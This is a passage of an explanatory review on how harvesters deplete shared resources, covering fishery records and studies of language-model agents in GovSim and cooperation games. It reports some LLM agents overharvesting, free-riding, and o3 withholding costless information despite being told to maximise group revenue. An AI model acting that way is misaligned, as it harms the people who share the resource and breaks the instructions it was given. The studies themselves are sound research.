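| Rule for dividing the pool | Outcome after 40 rounds |
|---|---|
| Equal shares | 5% of groups still had a pool, with all four players active |
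| Shares in proportion to what each player last returned | 60% still had a pool, but never with all four active |
| An even mixture of the two | 30% still had a pool, with all four active |

Equal shares let players live off what others returned. Proportional shares punished this too harshly, because a player who failed even once to return anything received nothing from then on and could not rejoin the game.

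To find a better rule, Koster and colleagues recorded several hundred games and trained neural networks to imitate the players. They then used reinforcement learning to train a planner on these simulated players, rewarding it for the group's total earnings. When the planner divided the pool among 40 new groups of people, total earnings were about two and a half times those under the proportional rule, and equality was just under 0.8 compared with just over 0.6. The pool lasted to the end in 65% of games, and in more than half of those all four players were still taking part.

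The planner typically excluded players who returned nothing for one to five rounds, then brought them back with a generous offer. It divided the pool more equally when the pool was full and was harsher when the pool was low.

*Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024), a preprint of the study, reduces this to a formula. The rule divides a fraction (*R*/200)²² of the pool equally, where *R* is the size of the pool, and the rest in proportion to what players returned. It divides only about 10% equally when the pool holds 180 units, about a third at 190, and all of it at 200. In the first comparison, this simple rule earned about as much as the trained planner and produced more equal results. A retrained planner later earned somewhat more than the rule, but its results were again less equal. Players preferred the simple rule and judged it fairer and easier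 to understand.

In a further experiment, groups played three games in a row. Earnings rose from the first game to the third under the retrained planner but fell under the proportional rule. Players gained experience in both cases, but whether it helped the group depended on the rule.

The effects of weaker interventions may not last. In *From self-interest to collective action*, Montero-Porras, Suchon and colleagues (2025) tested whether a default level of extraction changes how much people take from a common pool. At first, a pro-social default reduced extraction and an exploitative one raised it. Extraction later converged to the level of a group without a default, and the effect of the pro-social default faded faster. A default doesn't change the payoffs, so people who learn which choices earn them the most have little reason to stick to it.

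### Which groups recover unaided?

A group can recover without outside help if an action that spares the resource also benefits the agent that takes it. Firing the beam did this in the orchard, and so did guarding a territory. Cooperation did the same for two patient agents facing a severe collapse. The selfish boats in the simple fishery have no such action, so further learning only brings the fleet closer to its overfished equilibrium.

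Even when agents have such a move, they must find it, and more training does not guarantee that they will, as the apple pickers in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* showed. A shared signal can help when agents would gain from taking turns but cannot coordinate. If an agent would still gain by taking more after everyone had coordinated, someone has to change the rewards or the rules.

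Even then, the resource must survive long enough for better behaviour to matter. The 2017 orchard refilled after every 1,000 steps, so the agents had thousands of full orchards to practise on. The fish stock in Danassis and colleagues' simulation also started each episode full, and the degraded environment in the two-agent model recovered by chance after 100 steps on average. In all three, learning changed how the agents behaved, but the simulation restored the exhausted resource. A real fleet that fishes out its waters may still have no fish after it learns what it did wrong.

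## Does the same thing happen in real fisheries?

Fishing fleets have become far better at catching fish over the past century and a half, and many of the stocks they depend on have shrunk. Fisheries therefore provide real-world evidence on whether better harvesting can lower the long-run catch, and whether catch rates can stay high while the fish run out.

### How fast fleets improve

In 2019, Deng Palomares and Daniel Pauly combined more than 50 studies of how fast vessels' catching power grows. They found an average increase of about 2% a year from equipment such as GPS and fishfinders, according to their university, the University of British Columbia. At that rate, a fleet doubles its fishing power every 35 years without adding a boat. *Technological development in fisheries management* gives a higher average of 3.2% a year, which would double fishing power in 22 years. Managers often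 ignore this growth. If they count only boats and days at sea, fishing effort seems constant while the fleet's real capacity rises.

An increase of 2% a year would take the twelve-boat fishery past its peak yield within a working life. If the boats start at *z* = 0.3 and the stock settles quickly after each improvement, the total yield rises for about 26 years, until *z* reaches 0.5, and then declines. After 43 years the yield is back to its starting level, with less than half as many fish in the water as at the start.

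Worldwide figures are consistent with this pattern but can't confirm it. Saving Seafood (2019) reports that the number of fishing vessels grew from 1.7 million in 1950 to 3.7 million in 2015, while their combined engine power grew from 25 to 145 gigawatts. In most countries, the catch for a given amount of fishing effort dropped to a fifth of its 1950 level. Because fleets added boats as well as better equipment, these totals don't isolate the equipment's effect.

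### When better gear lowers the catch

The twelve-boat model assumed that boats fish for the same number of hours however skilled they become. *Welfare Effects of Changing Technological Efficiency in Regulated Open-Access Fisheries* (2022) drops this assumption. In its model, people decide how much to fish by comparing the price of fish with the cost of catching them, and ignore the effect on future stocks. Rules may restrict their gear or season, but nobody limits the catch.

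For a given stock size, more efficient gear brings in more fish at a lower price. In the long run, better gear raises the catch only if the stock is above the size that produces the maximum sustainable yield, the largest catch that the stock can replace year after year. Both fishers and buyers then gain. If the stock is already below that size, the long-run catch falls and both groups lose. The yield of the twelve-boat fishery also began to fall once the stock dropped below this size, which was half of *K* in that model.

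In the 2022 model, fishers cut back when better gear shrinks the catch, as long as a smaller catch earns less in total. But they don't cut back enough to protect the stock, because each remaining hour of fishing takes a larger share of it.

The result is mathematical. It assumes that the better gear costs nothing, and it compares long-run outcomes. If people discount later years, they start to lose from better gear only at a smaller stock size.

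*Welfare Effects of Changing Technological Efficiency in Regulated Open-Access Fisheries* cites the example of Norway's winter herring. Earlier research identified the power block, a machine for hauling in nets, as the main reason the stock collapsed.

Fleets may also keep growing after their catches start to fall. *Dynamic patterns of overexploitation in fisheries* (Perissi, Bardi and colleagues, 2017) compares catches with measures of fleet size or investment in several fisheries. California's sardine catch peaked at over 790,000 tons in 1936–37, but the number of boats peaked about ten years later. By the 1970s the annual catch was below 100 tons. In Britain, the fishing power of the trawler fleet also kept rising as its catch declined.

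Perissi and colleagues explain such histories with a predator–prey model in which catches pay for more fishing. The model fits the sardine data reasonably well, but the researchers adjusted three constants for each fishery and left out fish regrowth. The good fit is therefore weak evidence against other causes, such as changes in the ocean.

### Cod fishing in Lofoten

A much longer record comes from the Lofoten islands in northern Norway, where cod gather to spawn each winter. *Technological change and the Tragedy of the Commons* (Hannesson, Salvanes and Squires, 2008) follows this fishery from 1860 to 1988. A law of 1857 had opened it to everyone, and for most of the period nothing limited the catch. The fishermen moved from small open boats to decked sailing boats, then to engines, and in the 1950s to synthetic nets. Yet in the mid-1960s the catch per fisherman was little higher than a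 hundred years earlier.

Either the technology was not improving the fishing much, or a declining stock was cancelling the improvement. To find out, Hannesson and colleagues compared two measures. Labour productivity is the catch per fisherman. Total factor productivity, *A*, also takes account of the boats and the fish:

$$A=\frac{Y}{L^{0.65}\,B^{0.35}\,S^{\,b}}$$

Here *Y* is the catch, *L* the number of fishermen, *B* the number of boats and *S* the spawning stock. The exponent *b* measures how strongly the catch depends on the stock. If the stock halves and the same crews catch just as much, labour productivity stays the same but *A* rises, because the crews took the same catch from a smaller stock.

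Data on the stock begin in 1900. From then on, total factor productivity grew faster than labour productivity for every type of gear:

| Gear | Yearly growth in catch per fisherman | Yearly growth in total factor productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Gill nets | 1.81% | 2.09% |
| Long lines | 1.65% | 2.32% |
| Hand lines | 1.53% | 1.63% |
| Danish seine (a net hauled in with long ropes), from 1959 | 1.11% | 2.22% |

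Over eight decades, total factor productivity for long lines rose to 6.4 times its initial level, while the catch per fisherman rose to about 3.8 times. For gill nets and hand lines, crews became smaller, which raised the catch per fisherman and narrowed the gap between the two measures. Hannesson and colleagues attribute the gap to the decline of the stock, and think open access most probably led to that decline.

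Total factor productivity resembles an agent's competence because it measures how well people harvest after accounting for the state of the resource. The catch per fisherman also depends on how many fish are left, so it resembles the agent's return.

But Lofoten doesn't show returns falling as skill rose. The catch per fisherman, by weight, was almost three times as high in the 1970s and 1980s as in the 1860s, so the shrinking stock cancelled only part of the gain. Total factor productivity also measures competence only indirectly, because it counts every unrecorded change as progress. For example, the Lofoten records don't include boat size, so larger catches from bigger boats look like gains in skill. Scientists estimated the stock for 1900 to 1912 from the catch per fisherman, so the comparison is partly circular for those years.

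The Lofoten fishers also caused less and less of the decline. Until the early 1930s they took almost half of the total catch from this cod stock in some years, but after 1950 they seldom took more than a tenth. Offshore fleets were increasingly catching the fish young, before they could return to spawn. A Lofoten fisherman's catch therefore depended heavily on how much the offshore fleets improved.

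Rising prices made the fishery look healthier than it was. After adjusting for inflation, the catch per fisherman was worth 15 times as much in the 1970s and 1980s as in the 1860s, but it weighed less than three times as much. Fishermen who followed only their income would have had little reason to worry about the stock.

Many fishers distrusted better gear. In the 18th century they petitioned the king to ban gill nets and long lines. In 1958 the authorities banned the purse seine, a net that encircles whole shoals, which users of older gear saw as a threat. In the 2022 model, such a ban raises the long-run catch if the stock is already overfished, but Hannesson and colleagues emphasise the productivity that the fishery lost by banning efficient gear.

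### How catch rates hide depletion

Counting fish directly is difficult, so managers often rely on catch per unit effort, which is the catch divided by the amount of fishing, for example in hours or boat-days. It is the counterpart of an agent's reward per step. A common way to relate it to the number of fish, *N*, is

$$\text{catch per unit effort}=q\,N^{\beta}$$

where *q* again stands for skill and equipment. If β is 1, catch rates fall in proportion to the fish. If β is below 1, they fall more slowly, which fisheries scientists call hyperstability. The opposite, hyperdepletion, occurs when β is above 1, for instance because the fish have become harder to catch. Catch rates then make a stock look worse than it is.

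*Experimental demonstration of catch hyperstability from habitat aggregation, not effort sorting* (Dassow, Ross and colleagues, 2020) tested this relation in a Wisconsin lake with two connected basins. Over twelve weeks, the researchers moved largemouth bass from one basin to the other, reducing the first basin's population from 352 to as few as 25. Each week, three anglers picked at random from a fixed group of seven fished that basin for a set time. The anglers also fished a nearby lake whose population the researchers left alone, to account for weather and season.

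With the estimated exponent of 0.47, a 90% fall in the number of fish lowers the catch rate by only about 66%, since 0.1^0.47 is about 0.34. When an angler's catch rate has halved, about 77% of the fish are gone.

The exponent is uncertain because the experiment produced only about a dozen weekly estimates. The published p-value implies a 95% range of roughly 0.1 to 0.8. The catches show the pattern more directly. They fell by just over 60%, from about 4 fish an hour to 1.5, as the population fell by 79%, from about 350 to 75.

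Growing skill can't easily explain this, since the same group fished all summer and catch rates in the other lake stayed fairly constant. Bass prefer the shallow water along the shore, where the anglers fished. Dassow and colleagues suggest that as the anglers removed fish from the shallows, others moved in from deeper water.

Studies of rainbow trout in British Columbia found a different cause of hyperstability. Catch rates were hyperstable, with an exponent of 0.42, on lakes open to all anglers, but not on lakes where a single angler did all the fishing. Lakes with few trout attracted more skilled anglers, who kept the average catch rate up.

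Better equipment can add to either effect. If *q* grows 2% a year, it doubles in 35 years. If β is 0.47, the catch rate can then stay the same while the stock loses 77% of its fish.

This seems to have happened in two recreational fisheries in southern California, where anglers targeted barred sand bass and kelp bass where the fish gathered to spawn. Overfishing of these gatherings and environmental changes caused both regional stocks to collapse, while catch rates stayed high enough to suggest stable populations. Dassow and colleagues list exponents of 0.44 to 0.59 for the relationship between catch rate and abundance in the two fisheries, so a 90% loss of fish would lower catch rates by only 64% to 74%.

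The exponent *b* in Lofoten has a similar meaning, and Hannesson and colleagues' estimates of it range from 0.36 for gill nets to 0.73 for Danish seines. Halving the stock would reduce a gill-net boat's catch by only 22% if nothing else changed.

When catches depend so weakly on the stock, overfishing is harder to stop as well as to notice. *Welfare Effects of Changing Technological Efficency in Regulated Open-Access Fisheries* gives an example based on a Senegalese sardinella fishery, with an exponent of 0.22. If that stock halves, the total catch falls by only about a fifth after fishers adjust their effort. Below a certain stock size, the fleet therefore takes more than the remaining fish can replace, and the stock keeps shrinking.

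### Northern cod

The northern cod fishery off Newfoundland and Labrador was once the world's largest cod fishery. *Is scientific inquiry incompatible with government information control?* describes a nearly hundredfold fall in the mass of spawning cod before commercial fishing ended in 1992. Rose and Kulka (1999, cited by Dassow and colleagues) reported that catch per unit effort rose as the cod declined, and linked this to both the fish and the fishing boats crowding together.

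Surveys by research vessels show how boats could still find plenty of fish. In *Spatial and temporal variation in the density of northern cod* (1996), Hutchings sorted the survey hauls by weight. Between 1981 and 1992, hauls of less than 100 kg rose from 76% to 97% of the total, while hauls of 100 to 500 kg fell from 22% to 2%. But hauls of more than 500 kg stayed at around 1.5% until 1992, when they fell to zero. A trawler crew that knew where to find the densest shoals could therefore have kept filling its nets until about 1992.

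Inshore fishers had much clearer warnings. Their traps and gill nets stay in one place and catch the fish that come to them. Hutchings and Ferguson (2000), in *Temporal changes in harvesting dynamics of Canadian inshore fisheries*, found that these fishers reported catch rates falling by 40% for traps and 75% for gill nets between 1980 and 1991. Over the same years they switched to larger traps and finer mesh and left their gear in the water for longer. These changes should have raised catches, so the reported falls probably understate how much scarcer the cod had become inshore.

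Shelton (2005), in *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse*, tested the popular explanation that government scientists overestimated the stock because they trusted commercial catch rates too much. He re-estimated past stock sizes from research surveys alone and found that the commercial data had contributed to overestimates in some years. But he found no evidence that the scientists' assumption about how catch rates relate to stock size was a significant factor in the collapse. So although commercial catch rates were a poor guide to the number of cod, they did not necessarily cause the overfishing.

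Fishing may not have been the only cause of the cod's decline. Several cod stocks in the northwest Atlantic declined in the late 1980s and early 1990s, when fewer young fish were joining them and growth had slowed. Researchers also disagreed about whether the northern cod had moved south. Hutchings found no southward shift. Rose, deYoung and colleagues (2000), in *Distribution shifts and overfishing the northern cod (Gadus morhua)*, concluded that the fish had shifted south in the early 1990s, and that the change was not just an effect of boats fishing out one local population after another.

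### From fishing fleets to learning agents

Fishers improve by buying equipment and copying other boats, while the apple pickers learned only from their own rewards. Records from Lofoten or Newfoundland therefore can't show whether Q-learning or any other algorithm will deplete a resource, or how quickly.

Unlike a simulation, the evidence from real fisheries also can't separate an agent's own effect from that of the others. Nobody can rerun the Lofoten fishery with one motorised boat and the rest under sail while keeping prices, the weather and the offshore fleets the same. The bass experiment controlled the number of fish but kept the anglers' skill as constant as possible, so it tests only whether catch rates hide depletion. The well-documented fisheries may also be unrepresentative, since a collapse attracts more research than a fleet that improves without harming its stock.

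Fish stocks and the orchard regrow in much the same way, so fisheries are better evidence about how the resource behaves than about how the agents learn. The orchard may also show hyperstability, because agents that learn to head for the densest clumps of apples can keep picking quickly while the rest of the map empties. Researchers could estimate β far more precisely for the apple game than for any fishery, since the simulation records the position of every apple.

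## Do more capable language models preserve a shared resource?

Q-learning agents and fishing fleets get better at harvesting while they harvest, but language models mostly do not. Researchers test a model after its developer has trained it, and its parameters stay fixed during the test. The model can respond to earlier rounds of a game because its input includes a record of them, but it starts the next game with no memory of the last. The studies therefore compare different models, or one model under different instructions, and do not track reward over training time. They can show whether groups of more capable agents leave more of a resource intact, but not whether a group would ruin it by continuing to learn.

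### Five agents and a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known test, GovSim. Five copies of the same model share a lake that holds 100 tons of fish. Each month every agent privately decides how much to catch. The simulation carries out all five decisions at once and reveals them, and then the agents discuss what happened. The remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons. If the stock drops below 5 tons, the lake collapses for good. A run lasts at most twelve months. Two other versions replace the fish with grass for sheep or clean water for factories, with the same arithmetic.

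The group can take 50 tons a month from a full lake, and the lake will refill each time. That gives each agent 10 tons a month, or 120 over the year. If the agents empty the lake in the first month, they get 20 tons each.

Holding back is often in an agent's own interest in this game. Suppose four agents keep taking 10 tons each, and the fifth takes 15. The 45 tons left double to 90, and the lake refills after the next month's catch only if the fifth agent takes nothing that month. That agent gains 5 tons in the first month but gives up 10 in the second. Overfishing benefits a patient agent only near the end of the game, or if it expects the others to overfish first or to cut back to compensate.

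Even so, most of the fifteen models that Piatti and colleagues tested never preserved the resource for the full twelve months. They ran each model five times in each of the three versions. The table shows five of the models, with averages over each one's fifteen runs.

| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Months survived | Catch per agent | Equality | Over-usage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 9.3 | 66.0 | 94.4 | 10.8% |
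| Claude-3 Opus | 46.7% | 6.9 | 58.5 | 91.4 | 21.0% |
| Qwen-110B | 20.0% | 4.5 | 36.3 | 89.6 | 47.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 0% | 1.0 | 20.0 | 90.7 | 38.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 1.0 | 20.0 | 57.3 | 20.0% |

In 2024, larger and stronger models did better. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated part of the experiment with three runs per model and again found that large models could sustain the lake and small ones could not.

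### Equal shares of an empty lake

The last two columns of the table rank the models differently. Llama-3-70B's agents exhausted the resource in the first month of every run, but they split it fairly evenly, so the model scored slightly higher on equality than Qwen-110B.

Over-usage is harder to interpret. Piatti and colleagues describe it as the percentage of actions that exceed the sustainable threshold. Their formula counts an agent's catch as excessive if

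$$r_i^t>f(t)$$

where $r_i^t$ is what agent *i* takes in month *t*, and *f*(*t*) is the most that the whole group can take without shrinking the stock. For a full lake *f*(*t*) is 50 tons. Five agents that take 20 tons each empty the lake, but none of them takes more than 50, so the formula gives an over-usage of zero.

The published figures can't come from applying this formula to actual catches. Llama-3-70B scored 38.7%, but a run that ends in the first month can score at most 20%, because only one agent can take more than half of a full lake.

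The over-usage figures also don't fit a comparison with each agent's fair share of 10 tons. Llama-3-70B's equality score of 90.7 implies that at least four fifths of its catches were above 10 tons. The code may have counted what agents asked for, since several agents can each ask for more than 50 tons at the same time. Llama-3-8B scored better on over-usage than Claude-3 Opus even though it emptied every lake immediately, so survival and total catch are safer measures.

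*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) uses a version that does compare each agent's catch with its equal share of the sustainable total. Five agents taking 20 tons each would score 100%.

### Is the problem a failure to calculate?

Piatti and colleagues think most models failed because they couldn't work out the long-term effects of their catches on the group. To test this, they gave the models separate problems about the game. Models that more often chose a sustainable catch when asked on their own also survived longer in the full game, and this one skill accounted for 92% of the variation in survival between models. Yet no model chose a sustainable catch more than about 30% of the time. The correlation also isn't enough to tell which skill mattered, because larger models tend to do better at all of them.

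An experiment that gave agents a hint provides more direct evidence. The researchers told each agent how much the group could take in total, and that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than that. They call this universalization, after the moral question of what would happen if everybody acted the same way. Groups with the hint survived four months longer on average, and each agent's catch rose by 29 units. But the hint included the result of a calculation as well as a moral principle, and the calculation alone may have helped.

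Discussion also seems to have helped. In most conversations, the agents agreed on limits at or below the sustainable level. Piatti and colleagues report 22% more overuse when agents could not talk, though that figure relies on the doubtful over-usage measure.

Those agreements were fragile. In another experiment, four GPT-4o agents fished together for three months. Then a fifth joined, which had been instructed to maximise its own profit and not care about the others. The share of runs that lasted the full year fell from 53% to 33%, and the average catch per agent fell from 66 to 35. In some runs, the others persuaded the newcomer to take less.

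Simple programs can learn to preserve the lake by practising on it. *Kant-Q* (2026) trained basic Q-learning agents, which store their estimates in a table and don't use language, on a copy of the fishery. When each agent's reward was the group's total catch, the lake survived all twelve months and the agents caught an average of 113 tons each, though they split the catch unevenly, with an equality of 0.70. With the Kant-Q algorithm, which learns one action for all the agents to take, every agent caught the full 120 tons. GPT-4o, which had no practice, caught little more than half as much.

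Borah's study suggests that inability to calculate is no longer the main obstacle for many models. Four agents share a pool of 120 dollars that doubles each round, up to its cap, and each may take at most 30 dollars a round. Five of the six models in the main results kept the pool from running out for all twelve rounds in every run, including GPT-4o-mini, which had done poorly in GovSim. The sixth, o4-mini, did so in 40% of runs.

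Borah's game also gives agents less incentive to overharvest. In each round, an agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what the group leaves. Taking one more dollar therefore raises its pay that round by only a twelfth of a dollar, and leaves less to regrow.

Under this payment rule, a more efficient group can earn less. Efficiency measures how much of the sustainable harvest the group takes, and GPT-5 scored a perfect 1.00 compared with 0.81 for GPT-4o. But the GPT-4o group earned 1,052 compared with 925 for GPT-5, because it left more in the pool.

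Borah then let one agent, the "king", move after the others and take any amount of what remained. GPT-4o still preserved the pool in all five runs. GPT-5, a newer and more capable model, never did, and its pool lasted 3.8 rounds on average. With GPT-4o-mini, the pool collapsed in the first round every time, although the model had picked a sustainable amount in all fifty questions of a separate test, so a model that can identify a sustainable amount may still take more.

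### When there isn't enough for everyone

A group can look restrained simply because it needs little. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested this with four simulated households that generate electricity by day and use it at night. The households share an energy reserve that regrows fastest when it is half full. Each agent was told to keep its own electricity running, and couldn't communicate with the others or see what they had withdrawn.

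The researchers kept demand the same and varied only how fast the reserve regrew. GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 all preserved the reserve when demand was no higher than its fastest regrowth. All three overdrew it when demand was 10% or 20% higher, which a test under abundance alone would not have shown. At 20%, the reserve fell below its most productive level within five to seven rounds, and the agents' own supply later declined.

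Self-interest doesn't fully explain this result. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that perfectly selfish agents with a discount factor of 0.95 would preserve the reserve. The language models behaved more like selfish agents who cared less about the future. In the twelve-agent orchard, by contrast, rivals gave even a patient agent a reason to hurry.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) changed GovSim so that agents can starve. Each of the five agents needs 7 tons of fish a month and covers any shortfall from its savings. An agent that runs out of savings leaves the game permanently. In some runs, the agents could also write laws as short programs, test them on a copy of the game and vote on them. A law might cap catches, move savings between agents or expel a member.

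Rehm tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, with five runs per model in each condition. The main measure, intact-community survival, is the share of runs that last twelve months without anyone starving. This measure does not count expulsion as a loss.

When the lake could yield 50 tons a month and the agents needed only 35, the intact survival rate was 52.5% without laws and 75.0% with them. This difference of 9 runs out of 40 was no longer statistically significant after correction for the six comparisons Rehm made (p = 0.211). The 52.5% rate is close to GPT-4o's 53.3% from 2024, but the tests differ. The lake and at least one agent lasted the year in 72.5% of the runs without laws, including runs in which other agents starved.

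In the harshest condition, the lake shrank until it could yield only 28 tons a month, enough for four agents. Laws alone hardly helped, with one success in 40 runs compared with none. Rehm then tried two additions to the version with laws:

| Addition | Successful runs | How the successful groups survived |
|---|---|---|
| Extended reasoning before proposals and decisions | 11 of 40 (27.5%) | All 11 expelled members |
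| A shared reserve of 100 tons at the start | 11 of 40 (27.5%) | 10 kept all five members, mainly by sharing out the reserve |

More reasoning therefore helped the agents preserve the resource, but in every successful run they also reduced the number of agents to feed. The harvest in the 2017 orchard similarly recovered with fewer agents picking at any one time. The reserve and extended reasoning score the same on intact-community survival, even though the reserve usually saved everyone and extended reasoning never did.

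Without extended reasoning, the agents often proposed expulsion but rarely voted for it. Across all three lake conditions, 17% of proposed laws had a preview that named the member to be expelled, and only 1.6% of those laws passed. In a controlled test, Rehm put two versions of one expulsion law to a vote. The version that expelled the member immediately, with a preview naming them, passed 8% of the time. The version that delayed the expulsion, with a preview showing no effect, passed 55% of the time. Because the vote depended heavily on how the law was presented, it is risky to treat a survival rate as a fixed property of a model.

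### One model, several ways of reasoning

Changing how a model reasons can matter as much as changing the model. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran GovSim without discussion between agents. Every agent used Qwen3.5-35B, and only the reasoning instructions differed.

Under one set of instructions, called theory of mind, each agent predicted what the others would do and then chose its best response. Under the researchers' own method, theory of scene, each agent used the rules to work out how to divide the task and which part to do itself. Groups using theory of mind caught 207 tons in total, and groups using theory of scene caught 400. A steady sustainable harvest would yield 600.

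The survival scores were 32.2% and 85.2%. These appear to be percentages of the twelve months rather than of runs, because groups that caught exactly 100 tons scored 8.3%, or one month in twelve. If so, groups using the two methods lasted about 4 and 10 months.

Yuan and colleagues argue that an agent that expects the others to harvest has a reason to harvest first. In one variant, where agents also inferred the intentions behind the others' actions, the group's total was 117 tons, compared with 155 for agents that made no predictions. However, two other kinds of prediction did better than making no predictions.

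Theory of scene also gives agents part of the solution, because its instructions include splitting a contested resource into separate shares. When the researchers removed the step that identified the lake as contested, the total fell to 242 tons. The agents still divided the fish, but divided all of them rather than just the sustainable catch.

### When reasoning leads to free-riding

In a public goods game, players contribute to a common pot instead of drawing from a common stock. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave seven agents 20 tokens each per round, multiplied their contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally. If all seven share one pot, each contributed token returns about 0.23 tokens to the agent that gave it and 1.6 tokens to the group as a whole. The agents could also join a group whose members reward and punish one another. An agent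 earns 52 tokens a round if everyone contributes everything, and 40 if nobody contributes.

| Model | Average contribution | Average payoff per round | Free-riders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 46.8 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 48.1 | 0% |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 9.2 | 43.5 | 51% |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 39.8 | 69% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 9.3 | 43.7 | 7% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning effort | 11.1 | 41.5 | 0% |
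| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 12.6 | 37.0 | 30% |

Free-riders here are agents that contribute 5 tokens or fewer. The two o1 models fit the paper's conclusion that reasoning models cooperate less. The o3-mini results are less clear, because with more reasoning effort the agents contributed more on average but earned less. At high effort, they earned less than they would have if nobody had contributed.

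Punishment is a likely reason, since it takes one token from the punisher and three from the target. The ratio of punishments to rewards rose from 0.22 at low effort to 0.88 at high effort. The agents seem to get better at enforcing cooperation but spend too many tokens on it, though results at high effort varied widely between runs.

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) compares reasoning and non-reasoning versions of Gemini, DeepSeek and Claude models. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite such work as evidence that training for reasoning makes models less cooperative. But in their own tests of six more recent models, every model defected in games played only once, regardless of its size or whether it used reasoning.

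Defecting in such a game is not a mistake for an agent that wants only its own payoff. Tewolde and colleagues also changed the games so that cooperating could raise an agent's own payoff. Agents cooperated most when they could sign contracts that attached payments to actions, or hand their decision to a mediator whose plan everyone knew. In these games too, the agents mostly gave self-interested reasons in writing. A capable selfish agent will cooperate when the rules reward cooperation, as the herders in Ostrom's game would if they had to share enough of their profits.

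What agents know about each other also matters. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told each model that the other player was a copy of itself. GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash almost always did better than the Nash equilibrium in two-player games. In the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, GPT-5.6 Luna got about halfway from the equilibrium to the best joint result. An agent that expects a copy to make the same choice has some reason to cooperate, even though its choice can't influence the copy's. The researchers left these two models out of the larger team games because of the models' cost, and most of the smaller models did worse than the equilibrium in those games.

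### Withholding what costs nothing

Selfish calculation can't explain every failure to cooperate. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) studies ten agents that each hold different pieces of information and need four particular pieces to complete a task. There is no penalty for sending a copy, and the sender keeps the original. Every agent is instructed to maximise the whole group's revenue.

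A simple program that always asks for what it needs and sends what others ask for completes 204 tasks in twenty rounds. Groups of OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of that, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 79%.

To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated the two halves of the exchange one at a time. When a program answered every request, o3 reached 95% of the optimum, so it could ask for information and complete tasks well enough. When a program made every request and o3 only had to answer, o3 reached 15%. They conclude that o3 was withholding information.

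The same test is harder to interpret for o3-mini. Its result dropped from 50% to 17% with automatic requests, although it had answered about 95% of requests in the ordinary game. Automation should have removed an obstacle, so it must also have changed how the agents behaved, perhaps by sending them too many requests.

The comparison between o3 and o3-mini is striking, but it covers only two models. Across all eight models, the correlation between general capability and group performance was 0.16 (p = 0.71). With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the study found no clear relationship but can't rule out a strong one in either direction.

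### Why the results point in different directions

Much of the disagreement between results comes from differences between the games. In GovSim, an agent that thinks ahead often benefits from restraint, as long as the others hold back too. Better calculation therefore helps, and many of the models tested in 2024 calculated badly. In the public goods game, an agent that calculates its own payoff correctly contributes nothing unless it expects rewards or punishments. In the information game, sharing does not affect the sender's own payoff, so the result depends on whether the agent follows its instructions.

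Tests with a stock that can run out suggest that preserving a shared resource requires some minimum capability, but that more capability does not guarantee it. Under a king, the resource collapsed with GPT-5 but not with GPT-4o. In the energy game, three models from 2026 overdrew a reserve that selfish but patient agents would have kept. The public goods and information games are weaker evidence about depletion because nothing in them can run out.

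The stronger evidence that capability helps preserve a shared resource is also old. Most of the failures GovSim recorded in 2024 came from models that could seldom pick a sustainable catch, so they don't show what happens when every model can. Several of the 2026 studies used small or inexpensive models. Claude Opus 5.5 earned a high return in *OpenSocialJax*, but that return doesn't measure how many apples remained.

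Replacing all five agents with a stronger model also changes both each agent's own skill and the behaviour of the other four. Curvo and colleagues came closer to separating these effects by mixing DeepSeek-V3 with the weaker GPT-4o-mini, in ratios of four to one and two to three. They report that the stronger model could lead the weaker one to behave similarly. In the 2017 orchard, one agent's improvement could only leave fewer apples for the rest, whereas an agent that can talk may also persuade the others to take less.

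## What happens when agents compete for capacity that renews every round?

Charging points, roads and computer servers suffer from congestion, which means that demand exceeds a capacity that renews each round. A car park with two charging points still has two tomorrow, however many drivers want them today, whereas the orchard, the fisheries and the lake in GovSim could run down. The harm comes from too many agents choosing the same option at once, often while another goes unused.

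The standard example is the El Farol bar problem, which the economist W. Brian Arthur introduced in 1994. People enjoy an evening at the bar only if it isn't too crowded, and each must decide whether to go without knowing what the others will do. If they all expect the bar to be quiet, they all go, and it is crowded.

### Independent and correlated requests

Suppose *N* agents share a capacity of *C* units per round, and each asks for one unit with probability *C*/*N*, independently of the others. Average demand then equals *C*. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, use this simple rule as a baseline. They also work out what happens to total demand, *A*, if any two agents' choices have a correlation of ρ:

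$$\operatorname{Var}(A)=C\left(1-\frac{C}{N}\right)\bigl[1+(N-1)\rho\bigr]$$

Correlation between agents' choices does not change average demand, but it makes total demand vary more, and this effect grows with the number of agents. The table shows three ways four agents can share a capacity of two, each with an average demand of two.

| Requests in a round | Independent (ρ = 0) | All choose alike (ρ = 1) | Two agents picked at random (ρ = −1/3) |
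|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.25% | 50% | 0% |
| 1 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 37.5% | 0% | 100% |
| 3 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 6.25% | 50% | 0% |
| Overload (3 or 4) | 31.25% | 50% | 0% |

Independent choice is better than choosing alike but worse than taking turns, which the simulated fishing agents managed with a shared signal.

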